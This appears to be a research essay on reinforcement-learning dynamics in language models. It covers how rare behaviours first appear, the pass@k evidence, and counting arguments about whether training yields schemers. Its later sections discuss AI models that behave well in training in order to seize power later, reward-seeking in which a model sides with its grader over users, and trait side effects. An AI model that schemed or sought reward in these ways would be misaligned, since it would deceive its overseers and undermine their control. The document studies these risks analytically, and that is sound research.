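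Training can't directly strengthen an answer that the model never produces, because that answer never gets a score. Similarly, in evolution a variant has to appear before selection can spread it. A behaviour's current probability therefore acts as a local frequency and determines how long the first example takes to appear. Once an answer has a score, though, the gradient gives training an advantage over blind mutation.

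### A rare behaviour that earns more

The natural policy gradient is an idealised update that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, not its weights. If the model can adjust each behaviour's probability separately, then after training for a time t that probability is proportional to

p(0) × e^(At)

Here p(0) is the behaviour's starting probability and A is its advantage, meaning its reward minus a fixed baseline. Biologists use the same formula, which solves the replicator equation, for competing types that grow at different rates.

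Suppose behaviour A starts at a probability of 1 in 100 and has an advantage of 1, behaviour B starts at 1 in 100,000 and has an advantage of 2, and every other behaviour has an advantage of 0. B starts a thousand times rarer than A, but the ratio of B to A grows as e^t. B therefore overtakes A at time ln 1000, or about 6.9, when each has a probability of about 48%. By time 10, B's probability is about 96%.

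This calculation uses exact expected updates, which average over every possible answer, however rare. Real training uses only the answers the model produces. In 10,000 episodes (attempts at a task), A appears about 100 times. If B's probability stays at 0.00001, the chance that B never appears in those episodes is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%, and the median wait for its first appearance is about 69,000 episodes. B's higher reward has no effect until B appears.

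B's probability may also fall during the wait, because raising A's probability lowers the total left for other behaviours. If A reaches 99% and the other behaviours shrink in proportion, B's probability drops to about 1 in 10 million and its median wait becomes almost seven million episodes. The common structure usually won the RNA race in much the same way.

How rare a behaviour can be and still appear in training depends on the size of the run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from the company Reflection AI, reports more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning. If a behaviour was possible in every task and had a constant 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, it would appear about a thousand times in such a run. A behaviour with a 1 in 10 billion chance probably wouldn't appear at all.

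### Ordinary updates give common behaviours a larger lead

The natural policy gradient is kind to rare behaviours. As long as a behaviour is rare, its odds grow at a rate that doesn't depend on how rare it is. Reflection used a common algorithm called GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each task and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. For this algorithm, the company derived an approximate rule for a behaviour that occurs in a fraction π of answers:

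dL/dt = c g π(1 − π)

L is the logarithm of the odds, π/(1 − π). The selective advantage g is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and c is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Because of the factor of π, a behaviour that occurs a thousand times less often contributes a thousand times less to each update.

With c = 1 and selective advantages of 1 for A and 2 for B, A alone would take about 108 units of time to rise from a probability of 1 in 100 to one half. B alone would take about 50,000 to rise from 1 in 100,000 to one half. The time is roughly 1/(cgπ), where π is the starting probability, so it is inversely proportional to π, just as discovery time is inversely proportional to local frequency. This holds even with exact expected updates. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes "rich-get-richer"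 dynamics in reinforcement learning.

Reflection fitted the constant on one run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, the predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best answers the model could already produce in several attempts. The rule for behaviours also correctly predicted whether particular bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards. But Reflection measured each behaviour's starting frequency from a few dozen groups of answers, which is too small a sample to detect a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

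Reflection ran into the problem of first appearance when it wanted Beam to say that it didn't know an answer. Beam rarely did so at first, so the reward had too little to reinforce. Reflection therefore first trained Beam on examples, two thirds of which showed declining to answer, and then rewarded it for declining when it would otherwise have been wrong. The company also discarded questions on which every sampled answer earned the same reward, because they give GRPO no training signal.

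### Behaviours that rise together

The calculations so far treat each behaviour separately. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so rewarding one behaviour can make a similar one more likely before the model has produced the second. Suppose training raises the odds of behaviour A a hundredfold, bringing its probability to about one half, and B's similarity to A makes B ten times more likely relative to the other behaviours. B's probability then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20,000, whereas without the similarity it would have fallen to about 1 in 200,000.

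A low starting probability is therefore weaker evidence that a behaviour will never appear than the simple calculation suggests. As in Wagner's account, the behaviours the model already performs, and the weights it uses for them, also affect which unseen behaviours become more likely.

Beam is an example of this kind of leakage. Some of its tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add penalties to stop it.

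Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied a similar side effect in a controlled experiment. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the hints were right during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a later test. It did not do this when 10% or 25% of the training hints were right. Each question had four options, so a random hint would be right 25% of the time, and following the hints in those runs would have been no better than guessing.

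### Spread and first appearance

Soubki and colleagues describe such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, the change in its average level after a training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. If 10% of answers follow the hint and a step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the level rises to 15%. The covariance is 0.05, which is the same as the rise.

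The equation is exact, but it describes changes that have already happened, so it can't forecast a whole run. Early in training, a feature changes by about the learning rate times its covariance with reward, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses this approximation.

If no answer shows a trait, s is zero for every answer, so the covariance is also zero, however much reward the trait would earn. Soubki and colleagues make this point about a model with a fixed list of possible answers. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, but a trait too rare to appear in the samples still has no direct effect on the update.

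In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

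*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the model, enough extra variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out less likely. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Reflection's rule for GRPO gives a simple version of this trade-off. Suppose training is divided equally among n environments, and each specialised habit is reinforced in only one of them, while reward-seeking is reinforced in all of them. If both have the same selective advantage, reward-seeking can start n times rarer than each habit and still become common at about the same time.

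Varied tasks help a general strategy spread once the model samples it often enough for the average to be meaningful, but they don't explain where the first example comes from. If reward-seeking starts with a probability of 1 in 10 billion per attempt, a run of 100 million attempts will probably never reward it, however varied the tasks are, unless reinforcing other behaviours raises its probability first.

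### Does reinforcement learning find new answers?

A language model may solve a problem only occasionally. To detect this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models included Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage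 points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each problem on 2% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on half of the problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the rest, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@256 falls to about 51%.

A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning, so lucky guesses could explain the original models' success. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The original model also gave relatively high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that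 reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent and doesn't add new ones.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve. This fits the view that reinforcement learning is limited by which answers the model produces, because distillation provides solutions even when the model was unlikely to produce them itself.

Later studies often found the same pattern. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or answering more reliably, and the trained models rarely solved problems that the originals had failed in all eight attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop in pass@64 is weak evidence because it would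 amount to one problem in a set of 30.

The lost solutions may still be easy to recover. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Training mostly changed which opening step the models chose, and they could still complete the other solutions. Interventions aimed at the opening step restored up to 38% of the lost range of solutions without lowering pass@1. A solution can therefore be very rare in a model's samples even though a small change to the weights would recover it.

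Other experiments did find solutions that the original model had seemed unable to produce. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable during training. Training only on the hardest problems, those with no success in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the original model's. Training on easier problems could lower it, so overall pass@256 can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems.

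*AuXSpec* (2026) gives a larger example, a 27-billion-parameter model that learned to write formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% within 256 attempts before training. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier model hadn't, and missed one that the earlier model had solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might have narrowed it further. *AuXSpec* also cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, in which longer training expanded the range of solvable problems most where the original model was weak.

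The model that reinforcement learning starts from can also change the result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first learned from worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper suggests that the worked solutions had already supplied most of what the model could have discovered.

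These findings conflict less than they seem to. In these studies, a solution counts as "new" if the original model didn't produce it in a limited sample, but the model may still have had a small chance of producing it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, but training may make many thousands of attempts. Since every answer has some probability, amplifying an answer and discovering it differ only in degree. The frequency account predicts that training will usually amplify common answers first and will find rarer ones only with more attempts, harder problems or help from related behaviours.

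### Counting the goals that fit

Some arguments about AI risk concern a model's goals instead of its answers. A schemer is a model that behaves well during training as part of a strategy to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the case for expecting schemers in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. One argument is that many goals could motivate a model to scheme, because good behaviour in training would serve almost any of them, while far fewer goals lead a model to behave well for other reasons. If training selected among all the models that score highly, it would therefore probably select a schemer.

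A related argument is that if training favours simple goals and there are many scheming goals, the simplest available goal is likely to be a scheming one. Carlsmith keeps this argument separate from the claim that most high-scoring models are schemers. That claim doesn't imply that any particular schemer is simpler than a model with the intended goal. A schemer may even need extra machinery to work out when to behave well and when to defect.

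He also estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts like honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer needs the concepts of honesty and reward anyway, so a simpler goal saves parameters only in specifying which concept is the goal. Specifying one of 2^50 concepts takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

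Whether that saving is negligible depends on why training would favour simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simple goal frees parameters for other uses that earn reward, and 50 parameters would hardly matter. He also mentions Mingard's evidence that random weights tend to compute simple functions. Under that kind of bias, if each extra bit halved a goal's prior probability, a 50-bit difference would make the simpler goal about 10^15 times as likely as the other. But nobody knows whether the bias towards simple functions extends to goals.

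Carlsmith doubts the simplicity argument for another reason. If training always found the simplest long-term goal, whatever path it took, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen because hydrogen is a simpler concept. He thinks a goal more closely connected to the training is more likely. In evolutionary terms, he doubts that the global frequency of phenotypes determines the result regardless of the starting point.

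Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to the counting argument in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argued that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Networks do generalise, so treating every function as equally likely gives the wrong answer, and they saw no better reason to treat every goal as equally likely. They also doubted that a network has a separate component for goals that training could fill with almost any goal.

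The sampling experiments support the point about functions, but they don't show that schemers are rare. Tests of generalisation usually use new examples of the same kind as the training data, and a schemer would answer those correctly too. So we can't tell from good test results whether models with the intended goal fill more of weight space than schemers do.

### Three ways to count

The answer to the counting argument depends on what one counts. This table uses invented numbers for a case with one intended goal and 1,000 goals that would lead to scheming.

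| What one counts | Intended goal | Scheming goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 for scheming |
| Weight settings that produce each goal | 1,000,000 | 100 each, or 100,000 in total | 10 to 1 for the intended goal |
| Small changes from the present weights that lead to each goal | 2 | 6 in total | 3 to 1 for scheming |

Counting possible goals resembles Wagner's measure of evolvability, which counts distinct phenotypes and ignores how often mutations produce each one. But Wagner counted only phenotypes that mutations could reach, and he used the count to measure variety. His account gives no reason to infer from the number of possible goals how likely training is to produce any one of them.

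The frequency account supports counting weight settings, assuming that training reaches goals in proportion to the volume of weight space they fill. Belrose and Pope's objection is much weaker against this version, because it counts some functions more than others. A defender of the counting argument would then have to show that scheming goals together fill more of weight space than other goals do, and a long list of possible goals doesn't establish that.

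Wagner's neighbourhoods and Schaper and Louis's local frequency both depend on the starting point, so both accounts support counting the steps available from the model's current state. In reinforcement learning, the count should also reflect how often the model already produces the behaviour that the reward will strengthen. Pretraining could therefore matter more than the total number of possible goals, because it determines what the model does when reinforcement learning begins.

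A goal may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions and gain or lose influence through selection. A model could contain many such computations, some of which lead it to seek reward in one situation and follow instructions in another. Counting only complete goals would then leave out most of what training selects.

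### No goal has a measured frequency

Nobody has measured the frequency of any goal in a large model, whether by counting weight settings or by counting steps from a given state. Valle Pérez and colleagues counted functions, and Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of weight settings that produce a small language model's behaviour on a set of text. Models with different goals could behave identically on that text. Reflection measured how often Beam showed certain behaviours, which are also compatible with many goals.

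It is hard to establish even whether reinforcement learning makes a model more or less reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this by teaching versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two results may reflect a real difference between the models, but neither gives the probability that training produces a reward-seeker.

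Counting goals therefore can't justify a confident forecast that training will produce schemers, or that it won't. Anyone who says it almost certainly will, because so many goals lead to scheming, is assuming that those goals are also common in weight space or easy to reach from the present model. Those who expect no schemers because networks generalise well are assuming that the bias behind this generalisation also favours the intended goal over others that produce the same behaviour in training. Either assumption could be right, but experiments so far have measured the frequencies of functions, answers and habits, which isn't enough to support a confident claim about goals.
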